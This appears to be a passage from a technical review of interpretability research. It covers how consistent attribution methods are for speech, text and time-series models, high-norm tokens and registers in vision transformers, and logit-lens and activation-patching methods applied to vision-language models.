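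Models that look interchangeable can still differ. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) shows that two networks can give every input the same label and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six seeds of one speech recognition model had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings like those used in training, but up to 8.57 points apart on the more varied Common Voice collection. Attributions can also disagree when inputs have natural units, such as the named columns of a table. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), two kinds of model classified the same defendants identically, but the main factor was prior convictions in one and age in the other.

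When Shen and colleagues silenced whole words in the intent tasks, the nine versions largely agreed on which words mattered, so they were probably relying on the same ones. Yet the averaged scores disagreed about those words. On these tasks, the disagreement seems to come mostly from the fine-grained scores rather than from real differences between the models. There is no such evidence for the gender and speaker tasks, where either explanation could be right.

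Text classifiers have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of models that were built on BERT or one of three similar networks and differed only in the starting weights of the layers added on top. They measured the overlap between each pair's top 25% of tokens with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. For IG, the average over 16 combinations of network and dataset was 0.56.

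Two equally long lists with Jaccard similarity $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their items, so a similarity of 0.56 means about 72% of the tokens matched. Correcting for a chance level of 25% gives 0.62, compared with at most 0.375 for IG on most of the speech tasks. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks also differ, but it suggests that speech makes an existing fault worse.

Some of the agreement in text also has little to do with what the models learned. Zafar and colleagues replaced the trained layers on top of the encoder with random ones and compared the resulting attributions with those of the fully trained model. For plain gradients, the similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.68 between two trained models. For IG, it was 0.50, compared with 0.56 between two trained models. Agreement between seeds can therefore come from the shared encoder or from the text itself.

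*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that retraining had a limited effect on attribution scores, though the effect was larger for long sentences. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that image attribution maps also vary with the random seed, but that its proposed correlations between larger image regions vary much less.

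### Time series with known answers

Agreement can't show whether a highlighted part mattered. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) studied that question with synthetic data in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each example was a grid of 50 features, or measured quantities, over 50 time steps. They filled the grid with random series, then added 1 to certain cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They made 70 datasets by varying the layout of these cells and the kind of random series.

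Researchers trained LSTMs, transformers and temporal convolutional networks (TCNs), which slide filters along the time axis, and reported results for models with more than 95% accuracy. Most attribution methods, whether or not they used gradients, found the right time steps but marked nearly all the features within those steps as important. The results depended more on the network than on the attribution method. With the LSTM, hiding the high-scoring input values was not clearly more damaging than hiding random ones.

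Ismail and colleagues then gave the same grids to an image network, and the maps highlighted the informative cells. The maps were also accurate when the researchers rearranged each grid as one long series for a TCN, so the numbers themselves were not the obstacle. They concluded that the methods confuse time with features when an input has both, but they did not establish why. One possible cause is a loss of locality. A TCN's first layer mixes all the features at a time step, whereas an image network's first filters each cover a small patch, and a single long series has no other features to mix.

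Their repair, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time and features separately. Let $R(X)$ be the map that an existing attribution method produces for input $X$. The procedure sets all features at time $t$ to zero, computes a new map and adds up the changes:

$$\Delta_t = \sum \big|R(X) - R(X \text{ without time } t)\big|$$

If $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the procedure does the same for each feature $i$ at that time:

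$$\Delta_{i,t} = \sum \big|R(X) - R(X \text{ without feature } i \text{ at time } t)\big|$$

The final score is $\Delta_t \times \Delta_{i,t}$, or zero for time steps below the threshold. Applied to plain gradients on a TCN, rescaling raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative cells formed a fixed box, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the box moved. Both results were still far below a perfect score of 1. Rescaling is also slow, because a 50-by-50 grid can require up to 2,550 extra maps. In *WinTSR* (2024), rescaling took 176 to 725 minutes on three forecasting models, while a new variant that works on windows of time took about 2 to 6 minutes.

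In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, three of the same researchers (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) later changed the training instead. They repeatedly hid the features with the smallest gradients and trained the model to keep its output the same. The resulting maps improved for images and text as well as time series, so noisy gradients were not unique to time series. The method also slowed training, from 24 to 75 seconds per pass through the data on one image dataset.

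### Why later benchmarks disagree

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, placed the same short series near the start, middle or end of a window filled with noise. A consistent method should rank the points of the series in the same order each time. They measured consistency with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. On power demand data, IG scored 0.85 with an LSTM, 0.06 with a TCN and 0.03 with a transformer.

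The LSTM's score is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because a fixed preference for late time steps would produce the same ranking every time. Balestra and colleagues observed that the maps tended to favour the latest steps. In Ismail and colleagues' tests, LSTM maps were about as informative as random scores.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that the tests are at fault because they remove all the top-scoring points at once. If one point raises a probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both leaves the probability unchanged, although both points matter. Jang and colleagues therefore remove points one by one and add up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.6 in this example.

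By this measure, IG scored 0.342 on predicting deaths in hospital, and three newer methods designed for time series scored 0.204, 0.027 and 0.013. TIMING, a version of IG that leaves random stretches of the series unchanged along the path, scored 0.366. Leaving random single points unchanged scored up to 0.354, so keeping whole stretches made little difference here. On data from industrial boilers, TIMING did much better than IG, scoring 1.578 to IG's 0.752. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method could inflate its score by alternating between points that raise the output and points that lower it.

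The method that scored 0.027 was TimeX++. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), which extends TimeX++, reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that on a synthetic series, TimeX++ focuses on the planted peaks while IG marks needlessly large areas. Both results may be correct, because one test measures which points change the model's output and the other measures whether the attribution map matches the planted pattern. As Jang and colleagues point out, a model isn't guaranteed to use that pattern.

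### How large should a unit be?

Most evidence suggests that attribution works no better when speech and time series are cut at natural boundaries than when they are cut elsewhere, so the lack of natural units is probably not the only problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series for SHAP, which scores pieces by removing them in many combinations. The number of pieces mattered more than where the cuts fell, and pieces of equal length usually worked best.

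In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) found that LIME's accuracy on speech varied with how the audio was divided. They used recordings in which linguists had marked the start and end of every phoneme, and checked whether LIME could find the piece of audio that a recognised phoneme came from. They silenced only pieces close to that phoneme. LIME ranked the right piece among its top three 76% of the time with the linguists' segments and 96% of the time with equal pieces of 70 milliseconds, compared with about 10% for random rankings. The measure favoured the equal pieces somewhat, because nearly 40% of phonemes overlapped more than one of them and finding any one counted as a success.

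LIME was barely better than chance on most of Shen and colleagues' tests with much smaller pieces. The tasks differ, but together these experiments suggest that a piece must be large enough for its removal to affect the output, and that its exact boundaries matter less.

Larger units don't always help, though. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens. Agreement between the scores for differently initialised text classifiers rose in all eight tests on film reviews and medical abstracts, but fell in all four on Wikipedia articles.

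In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) use the attention weights of Whisper, a speech recogniser, to link each word of a transcript to stretches of audio. On a normalised scale from 0 to 1, their method scored 0.78 for stability, compared with 0.63 for IG and 0.60 for LIME. They tested stability by adding mild noise or shifting the recording slightly, not by retraining the model. Their method also located words better than IG did (0.72 to 0.60), but that measure assumes that the evidence for a word lies where the speaker said it, and a recogniser can also guess a word from its context.

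A stretch of time may be the wrong unit for attribution when the task is to recognise a speaker. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) introduced the word-silencing approach that Shen and colleagues followed, but it also scores features of how someone speaks. For time series, *FLEXtime* (2024) divides the signal with a bank of frequency filters, *ShapeX* (2025) looks for characteristic shapes learned from the data, and *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) groups related variables over a stretch of time. On four datasets, GroupSegment-SHAP's scores varied less than those of ordinary SHAP when the researchers changed the reference data used in place of missing values.

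## Does an image token describe the patch it came from?

Most vision transformers add an extra token, called the class token, to the image patches, and its final vector summarises the whole image. In the last attention layer, the class token gives each patch a weight, and researchers display these weights over the photograph as an attention map. If the patches showing a dog are bright, people conclude that the model used the dog. That conclusion depends on the locality assumption, which here means that the activation at the dog's position describes the dog.

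### How background patches become storage

Attention mixes information between positions, so what a layer adds at a patch's position need not describe that part of the picture. The added vectors can also be much larger than the patch's own embedding, so halfway through the network the token for a patch of sky may hold mostly information about a dog elsewhere in the picture.

Training can favour replacing a patch's own content with information about the whole image. Most pretraining methods apply their loss only to the class token, as Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, so a patch's vector matters only through what it passes on to other tokens. Suppose 50 of the 196 patches in a photo of a dog show the same blue sky. Overwriting one of them loses nothing, because the other 49 carry the same information,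 but overwriting the dog's eye might change the network's answer. If the network benefits from storing intermediate results about the whole image, it loses the least information by storing them in the sky patches.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found this pattern while investigating why LOST, a method that locates objects without labels, worked well with features from the DINO model but poorly with those from its successor, DINOv2, which did well at other tasks that need local detail. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a norm below 100 at the output, but a few were far longer, with 2.37% above a cutoff of 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. They tended to sit on patches that looked much like their neighbours, often plain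 background.

The researchers trained linear probes to find out what the tokens contained. Each probe is a simple model that predicts one fact from a single token's vector.

| What the probe reads | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Image class, ImageNet (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
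| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

High-norm tokens hold less information about their own patch than other tokens do, and more about the whole image. They keep some local information, since 22.8% is still far better than guessing among so many positions. Darcet and colleagues write that they couldn't fully determine which aspects of training lead to high-norm tokens. A missing patch loss can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 has a separate loss for its patch tokens.

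As a remedy, they give the model dedicated storage by appending a few extra tokens, called registers. These tokens have learned starting values and belong to no patch, and they discard the tokens' outputs at the end. Researchers had already tried similar memory tokens in translation models. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared from all three kinds of model they retrained. On one set of photographs, LOST's success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2. The rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, with OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

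### Moving the storage by hand

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in a small OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. They appended an empty token, copied each such neuron's highest activation into it and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norms moved to the new token. The same change raised LOST's success rate on DINOv2 from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. Switching the neurons off entirely reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the outliers somewhere.

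The same method gives causal evidence that a high-norm token loses its local content. Writing a false label on an object often fools CLIP models, and this attack worked 50.5% of the time in Jiang and colleagues' test. When they moved the high-norm outliers onto the patches containing the writing, the attack worked only 7.5% of the time, about the same as when they painted over the writing in the image.

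The outliers also appear in vision-language models, which take their visual tokens from such encoders. In a LLaVA model, Jiang and colleagues found that the language model's attention was concentrated on the outlier tokens. Adding a register removed these attention peaks and left the average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

### Clean maps that still mislead

Registers make attention maps look better, but Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, asked whether the maps also become accurate. They call the idea behind such maps the patch integration assumption: the model's summary of an image is a weighted average of its patch features, and the attention map shows the weights. In a model with registers, the last attention layer gives the class token

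$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

where $a$ is an attention weight and $v$ is the vector that a token passes on. The map displays only the weights in the first sum. If the second sum dominates, the map can be perfectly clean and explain very little.

Lappe and Giese tested four DINOv2 models with registers, ranging from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The two smaller models attended mainly to patches, while the two larger ones attended more to registers. In the largest model, the split varied widely from image to image.

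Large weights don't prove a large influence, because the vectors they multiply may be short. The researchers recomputed the last layer's output with attention to the registers set to zero, then with attention to the patches set to zero. They compared each result with the full output using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether the same pairs of images are similar in both sets of vectors. For the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the largest model, the patch-only output no longer matched the full output well, and the register-only output came closer. A classifier trained on the full output, with one example for each of 1,000 classes, did poorly on the patch-only output of the two larger models.

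In one example from the largest model, the map looked much cleaner than the one from the model without registers. But the cosine similarity between the patch contribution and the full output was −0.0092, so the two vectors were almost perpendicular. Lappe and Giese note that the gap is not this large for every image.

Their test covers only the last layer. Registers also get their contents from the image, through attention in earlier layers, so a patch that looks dark on the final map may have supplied much of what the registers hold. Leaving out registers doesn't solve the problem, because the class token carries its own vector forward from layer to layer, and in the largest DINOv2 model without registers this older vector dominates the final output. Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers.

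### Which models are affected?

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments on more models. They defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the highest norms, so every model has some by definition, and tested how well a single token identifies the image's class:

| Model | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
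| DINOv2 giant | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3 medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The original finding holds for the first three models. DINOv2 small has no real outliers, and the difference is slight. Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers, which process an image at several resolutions, and in PVT the class is harder to predict from outliers than from ordinary tokens. The loss of local information is also less uniform than the first study suggested. In OpenCLIP base, a probe predicted the exact position slightly more often from outliers (8.2%) than from ordinary tokens (6.8%), although its predictions from outliers were farther off on average.

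Model size doesn't determine which models have high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that OpenCLIP base has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP huge. Darcet and colleagues had also seen them in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so their size threshold applies only to DINOv2.

The two teams disagree about DINOv2 large. Darcet and colleagues count it among the models with high-norm tokens, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that dominate its attention map without having unusual norms. They may disagree because they measured norms at different points in the model. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, report that norms in this model drop sharply in the final block. They therefore measured one block earlier and found an average norm of 523 for the suspect patches and 54 for other background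 patches.

The original DINO has no high-norm tokens, and both teams treat it as an exception, but by another measure it has the fault too. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch whose vector is most similar to the class token lies inside the box that people drew around the object. For DINO it did in 45.3% of images, compared with 71.1% for a convolutional network with the same training. An ordinary supervised vision transformer scored 42.7% without registers and 41.5% with them, so registers don't repair the fault by this measure.

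Some of these hits are luck, since an object can fill much of a photograph. The misses matter because an explanation based on similarity to the class token would highlight patches that the model can do without. Accuracy barely changed when Shi and colleagues hid the half of the patches most similar to the class token, but it fell by up to 60% when they hid the 70% that were least similar.

They attribute this to training on whole-image labels combined with attention that spans the whole image. When they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer, the share of hits rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

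### Keeping local and global information apart

Ma and colleagues looked for where global information enters the patches. In DINOv2 large, the patches that later cause problems first attend unusually strongly to the class token, around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rise sharply around layer 17, and from about layer 18 the class token attends heavily to them.

To test whether the first step causes the others, the researchers capped the attention from each patch to the class token. Tighter caps produced lower norms. When they blocked this attention entirely, the average norm of the suspect patches fell by 76%, from 523 to 124, and the class token's attention to them fell by about 60%. The average norm of ordinary background patches fell only slightly, from 54 to 49. The suspect patches still had higher norms than the background, which suggests that the pathway isn't the only cause. It may work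 together with the neurons that Jiang and colleagues found.

Blocking the pathway also helps without retraining. With the largest DINOv2 model, an object-finding method called TokenCut succeeded on 52.4% of one set of photographs, and blocking raised this to 62.1%, compared with 64.8% for trained registers. A further edit, which removes directions associated with the class token from the patches' value vectors, reached 65.3%. Ma and colleagues have not trained a model from scratch this way. They also judged attention maps by how well the maps outline the object, which doesn't show whether the class token's output depends on the highlighted patches.

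Marouani and colleagues noticed that the normalisation step before attention already pushes class and patch vectors apart, although both pass through the same weights. They trained models that give each kind of token its own normalisation layers throughout and its own projections in the early layers. This improved segmentation by up to 2.2 points and added 8% to the number of parameters. It reduces the conflict, but the tokens still exchange information through attention.

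### Do language models have the same fault?

The weights a position assigns in an attention layer must add up to 1, so an attention head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that language models put much of it on the first few tokens, whatever those are, and called these tokens attention sinks. When Llama 2 13B could attend to only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well, at 5.60. The researchers also trained small models with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, much like a register.

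*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) linked sinks to a few very large values in the residual stream. In LLaMA2 7B, these values occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In some other models, they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". Such tokens carry little meaning, so the model can use them for storage without losing much information, as it can with a patch of sky. Setting four of these values to zero cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their usual average had almost no effect, so they act as constants that don't depend on the text.

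Sun and colleagues found similar constants in vision transformers and concluded that registers are also fixed biases, not summaries of the image. Lappe and Giese disagree. The most prominent register in their largest model looks nearly identical across images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. But a few huge coordinates produce that figure, and normalisation shrinks them before attention uses the vector. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) deliberately uses registers to carry information between images in a sequence.

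Both sides may be partly right. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in the largest DINOv2 model. Some pass on almost nothing, which lets an attention head have almost no effect, while others send the same substantial vector to many positions. Even for the second kind, replacing the vector with one from another image changed the model's output fairly little. So a probe can read the image's class from a token even though much of what the token sends to other positions is the same for every image. When registers were added, they took on the role of both kinds of sink.

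The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sinks also occur in BERT and in multimodal models, and *XLSR-Transducer* (2024) applied the idea to live speech recognition by letting the model keep attending to the first few frames of audio. The problem is therefore common to transformers, but it does more damage to explanations of images. Sinks in a language model usually sit at predictable places, such as the first token, which a researcher can leave out of a map, while in a vision transformer their positions change from image to image. Any image patch can also become a summary of the whole picture, because it receives information from every other patch, whereas the first token in a model that reads from left to right receives nothing from the words after it and so can't summarize the text.

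## Can tools for reading and swapping a language model's activations be used on images?

A visual token may hold information about its own patch, the whole picture or neither, and you can't tell which from its numbers alone. Language model researchers have two standard tools for finding out what an activation holds. The logit lens translates the activation into words, and activation patching copies it into another run of the model to see how the answer changes. Both tools rely on the discreteness assumption, because the logit lens needs a vocabulary to translate into and patching experiments on text usually take their replacement words from one.

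### Reading a patch as a word

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 for text models. It takes the residual stream $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final steps to it straight away:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is its output matrix. After the last layer, $p$ is the model's actual prediction of the next token. After an earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

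In a text model, training pushes the final vector at each position to give the next word a high score. Because the residual stream is a running sum, it may already give the right word a high score some layers before the end. The lens therefore assumes that an activation is partway to a word prediction. Even in text it works best near the output, and Krojer and colleagues note that its reliability varies a lot between models.

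The loss covers only the caption, so it doesn't depend on what the final vector at an image position predicts. A visual token affects the loss only through later positions that attend to it. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) nevertheless treats $p$ at a visual token as a description of what the patch shows, such as "cat" or "bottle".

Krojer and colleagues found a counterexample in pictures of printed words. On a visual token where their method returned "couch", the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", apparently because the language model was still predicting how the text would continue. The lens does this with text too, but this causes no confusion because the researcher already knows the word at that position and wants the prediction. With a photograph, the researcher wants the content, so part of the failure comes from using a tool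 that shows predictions to identify what is in the image.

### Comparing patches with words in context

Krojer and colleagues describe such lenses as one procedure with interchangeable parts. Each lens has a list of candidate descriptions, a reference vector for each candidate and a measure of similarity, and it returns the candidates whose vectors are most similar to the activation. The logit lens takes its reference vectors from the output matrix, while EmbeddingLens takes them from the input word table. In both, the candidates are single vocabulary entries, and the reference vectors stay the same whichever layer the activation comes from.

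LatentLens replaces the word table, which has only one row for all senses of a word, with vectors of words in context. It runs 2.99 million captions through the language model and stores these vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry. To read a visual token, it computes the token's cosine similarity with every stored vector and returns the closest matches with their source captions. For example, one patch of a building matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories, where the word clearly means floors.

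They tested 15 VLMs. They built nine of these by pairing three language models with three vision encoders and training only the projector between each pair. The other six were existing models. GPT-5 was shown each image with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and it judged the top five words from each lens. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. People also judged 1,020 of the cases, and their agreement with GPT-5 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68.

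Averaged over models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. All three read the same activations, so the two older lenses scored low because of their reference sets, not because the tokens were meaningless. The logit lens did much better in late layers, though, reaching 60–80% on models built on the language model OLMo.

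Visual tokens entering the language model are most similar to text vectors from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, where the model has already interpreted words in context. This helps explain why the word table is a poor match for them. The result held even with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text.

Some of the gap probably arises because every LatentLens candidate comes from a photo caption, while a vocabulary also contains word fragments, punctuation and words in other languages. A random caption word such as "tree" or "wall" has a fair chance of matching some part of a photograph. Judging the same words against an unrelated picture would show how large this effect is. The 68% also includes matches elsewhere in the image, so it doesn't measure locality.

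With the new reference set, LatentLens at first scored only 33–35% on two of the larger models. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced such drops to "hub neighbours", a few stored vectors that were closest to most visual tokens whatever the picture showed. Standardising each coordinate separately for visual and text vectors removed the hubs, and the three worst-affected models then scored roughly 50–80% across all layers.

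Similarity to text can also mislead because part of what makes a visual token resemble text seems to obscure the image. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, computed the main directions along which caption embeddings vary and found that these were nearly the same for different collections of text. When they removed these directions from the visual tokens, a simple classifier recognised objects from the tokens more accurately throughout the language model.

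### What a list of likely words leaves out

In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) interpreted visual tokens without using words. They ran 740 photographs through three VLMs with no text prompt and applied independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the vectors' scores are statistically independent, to the visual tokens at each layer. They then checked which image regions scored highest on each direction.

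Some directions responded to an object, such as broccoli or a zebra, and others to a position in the frame, such as the upper left, regardless of what appeared there. In Qwen3-VL-8B, position directions became much more common in the deeper layers, while object directions became rarer. A few directions responded to black regions of different objects, but the researchers give only examples of colour directions, without counts.

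English has words for "black" and "upper left", but a patch's position is rarely a likely next word, so a list of the five most likely words won't show it. LatentLens may also miss it, because its judge looks for words that match the picture's content. Some of the tokens counted as uninterpretable could hold this kind of information. Kitano and colleagues note that their directions show only what information is available in the tokens, not whether the model uses it.

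Word scores can contain useful information even when the top five words are meaningless. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) compares words within one category instead of using the top of the list. To look for evidence that a car is yellow, its method, VELens, takes the patches inside a box around the car and counts how many other colour words rank below "yellow". "Yellow" might be 9,000th in the whole vocabulary and still rank above "red" and "blue". A small classifier then combines the results from all layers.

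Combined with a separate check for the object itself, this method detected an object together with its colour, material or shape at an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. AUC is the chance that a true case scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method needs labelled examples and a list of possible answers. So the logit lens seems better at testing a specific guess about a patch than at naming the patch unaided.

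### Copying activations between runs

A lens can show that a token contains "yellow" without showing that this affects the model's answer. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied whether their interpretations are relevant to a VLM's later behavior. Activation patching tests such effects directly, and researchers also use it on robot policies and on the directions behind refusals.

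Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The clean run uses this prompt, and the researcher saves the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but restores one activation from the clean run. If $D$ is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", the effect of that activation is

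$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is $(1+2)/(4+2) = 0.5$, so restoring the activation recovered half of the difference. An activation that plays no part would have an effect of about 0. The effect is negative if restoring the activation pushes $D$ below its corrupted value, and greater than 1 if it pushes $D$ above its clean value.

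Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean one is necessary. The two tests give different results when a model stores a fact twice. If either of two attention heads can supply "Paris", restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one doesn't change the answer.

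The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the input. In text, researchers usually either swap a word for a related one with the same number of tokens, so that the positions still line up, or add strong Gaussian noise to the word's embedding. Zhang and Nanda found that on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak around layer 16 that was two to five times as high as the peak from swaps.

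They also studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, Mary. Under a swap, these heads worked the same way but with the two names exchanged. Under noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. An earlier group of heads guides these ones. Restoring that group recovered the whole effect under a swap (1.04) but only about half under noise (0.49), apparently because noise damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information.

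Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens rather than adding noise wherever possible. They don't dismiss all results from noise, and on some arithmetic tasks swaps gave the sharper peaks. They accept noise where no comparable token exists, as is largely the case with images.

### Why a photograph has no word swap

Visual tokens don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so a researcher can't swap "puppy" for "goat" in an image as they could in a sentence, and the puppy covers many patches. A second photograph, of a goat, will also have different grass, light and framing, and the same patch position may show an ear in one photograph and a fence in the other. Even if the researcher changes only a few pixels, the vision encoder can spread the difference to other visual tokens before the language model receives them.

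In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) settled for pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled property. Their pipeline, NOTICE, takes these "semantic image pairs" from three existing datasets. One varies the subject, verb or object of a scene, pairing a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass, for example. Another varies the state of an object, such as whether a building is modern or ancient, and the third varies the expression on a face. The model has to choose between two answers, such as "happy" and "angry".

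The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP, an older model whose text layers read the image through separate cross-attention. In BLIP, adding noise to the image gave large effects only in the last of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. When image pairs were used instead of noise, the large effects were in the middle layers, roughly as with word swaps. Pairs made by repainting part of a photograph with the image generator Stable Diffusion gave results much like those from real photographs.

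Using both image pairs and word swaps, the researchers found three cross-attention heads in BLIP with large effects across all three datasets. One mattered for changes to the image, one for changes to the text and one for both. The head that mattered for both links a word to the matching image patches, and for questions about emotion it attends to the mouth. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both kinds of change mainly spread attention away from a few outlier image patches. The researchers inferred these roles from attention maps, which are weaker evidence than the activation patching results.

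The case for image pairs over noise is plausible but partly circular. Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the pairs because they highlight middle layers, which earlier studies of transformers also found important, but nobody knows which layers matter in BLIP. They patched only questions that the model answered correctly. BLIP's accuracy on the subject–verb–object questions was 16.1%, partly because the scoring required the exact wording, so the results describe a minority of cases. Because they restored activations at text positions, their results can show where the difference between "puppy" and "goat" affects the answer, but not which part of the picture supplied it.

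### Noise is still common

*Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the whole image, and *Where To Look?* (2026) does the same to study the vision encoder. A mildly noisy image still resembles a real photograph, such as one taken in poor light. Adding noise directly to the visual tokens is riskier because it may create vectors that the projector would never produce.

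Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, asked five vision-language models whether a certain object was in a picture. The absent objects they asked about often occur alongside the ones present. They added noise with three times the tokens' standard deviation to every visual token, which reduced accuracy to about 50%, and then restored one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. Restoring some layers had a larger effect when the model answered correctly, and restoring others had a larger effect when it reported an object that wasn't there.

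In a follow-up test with no noise in the input, the researchers weakened the outputs of the layers they had linked to false reports. On new questions, false reports fell by 40–76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Weakening the same number of random layers brought no such improvement, so the layers they had found using noise do matter for this error.

Noise is less informative than a pair of real photographs about what those layers carry, because it wipes out the objects, colours and layout all at once. A layer that only detects a normal image could be mistaken for one that recognises the missing dog. With two real photographs, both runs contain a normal image, so the effect of detecting one largely cancels out.

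When Liu and colleagues restored a group of layers together, the joint effect averaged about a third of the sum of the individual effects' absolute values. They conclude that the layers carry overlapping information, though individual effects of opposite sign would also lower this fraction.

### Edits, flips and averages

Other recent studies avoid noise in ways that suit particular questions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors the image, which turns "left" into "right" and keeps the task equally hard. This works only for questions about left and right, and it moves nearly every patch to a new position. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the image fixed and changes the prompt, so that the model should answer either from the image or from general knowledge. This can show how the model chooses between the two, but not how it reads the image.

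*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) replaces activations with their average over all images and positions. The average is typical in size for its layer but contains no details of any one image, so the method can test whether the model needs those details. But an average of valid activations may not be valid.

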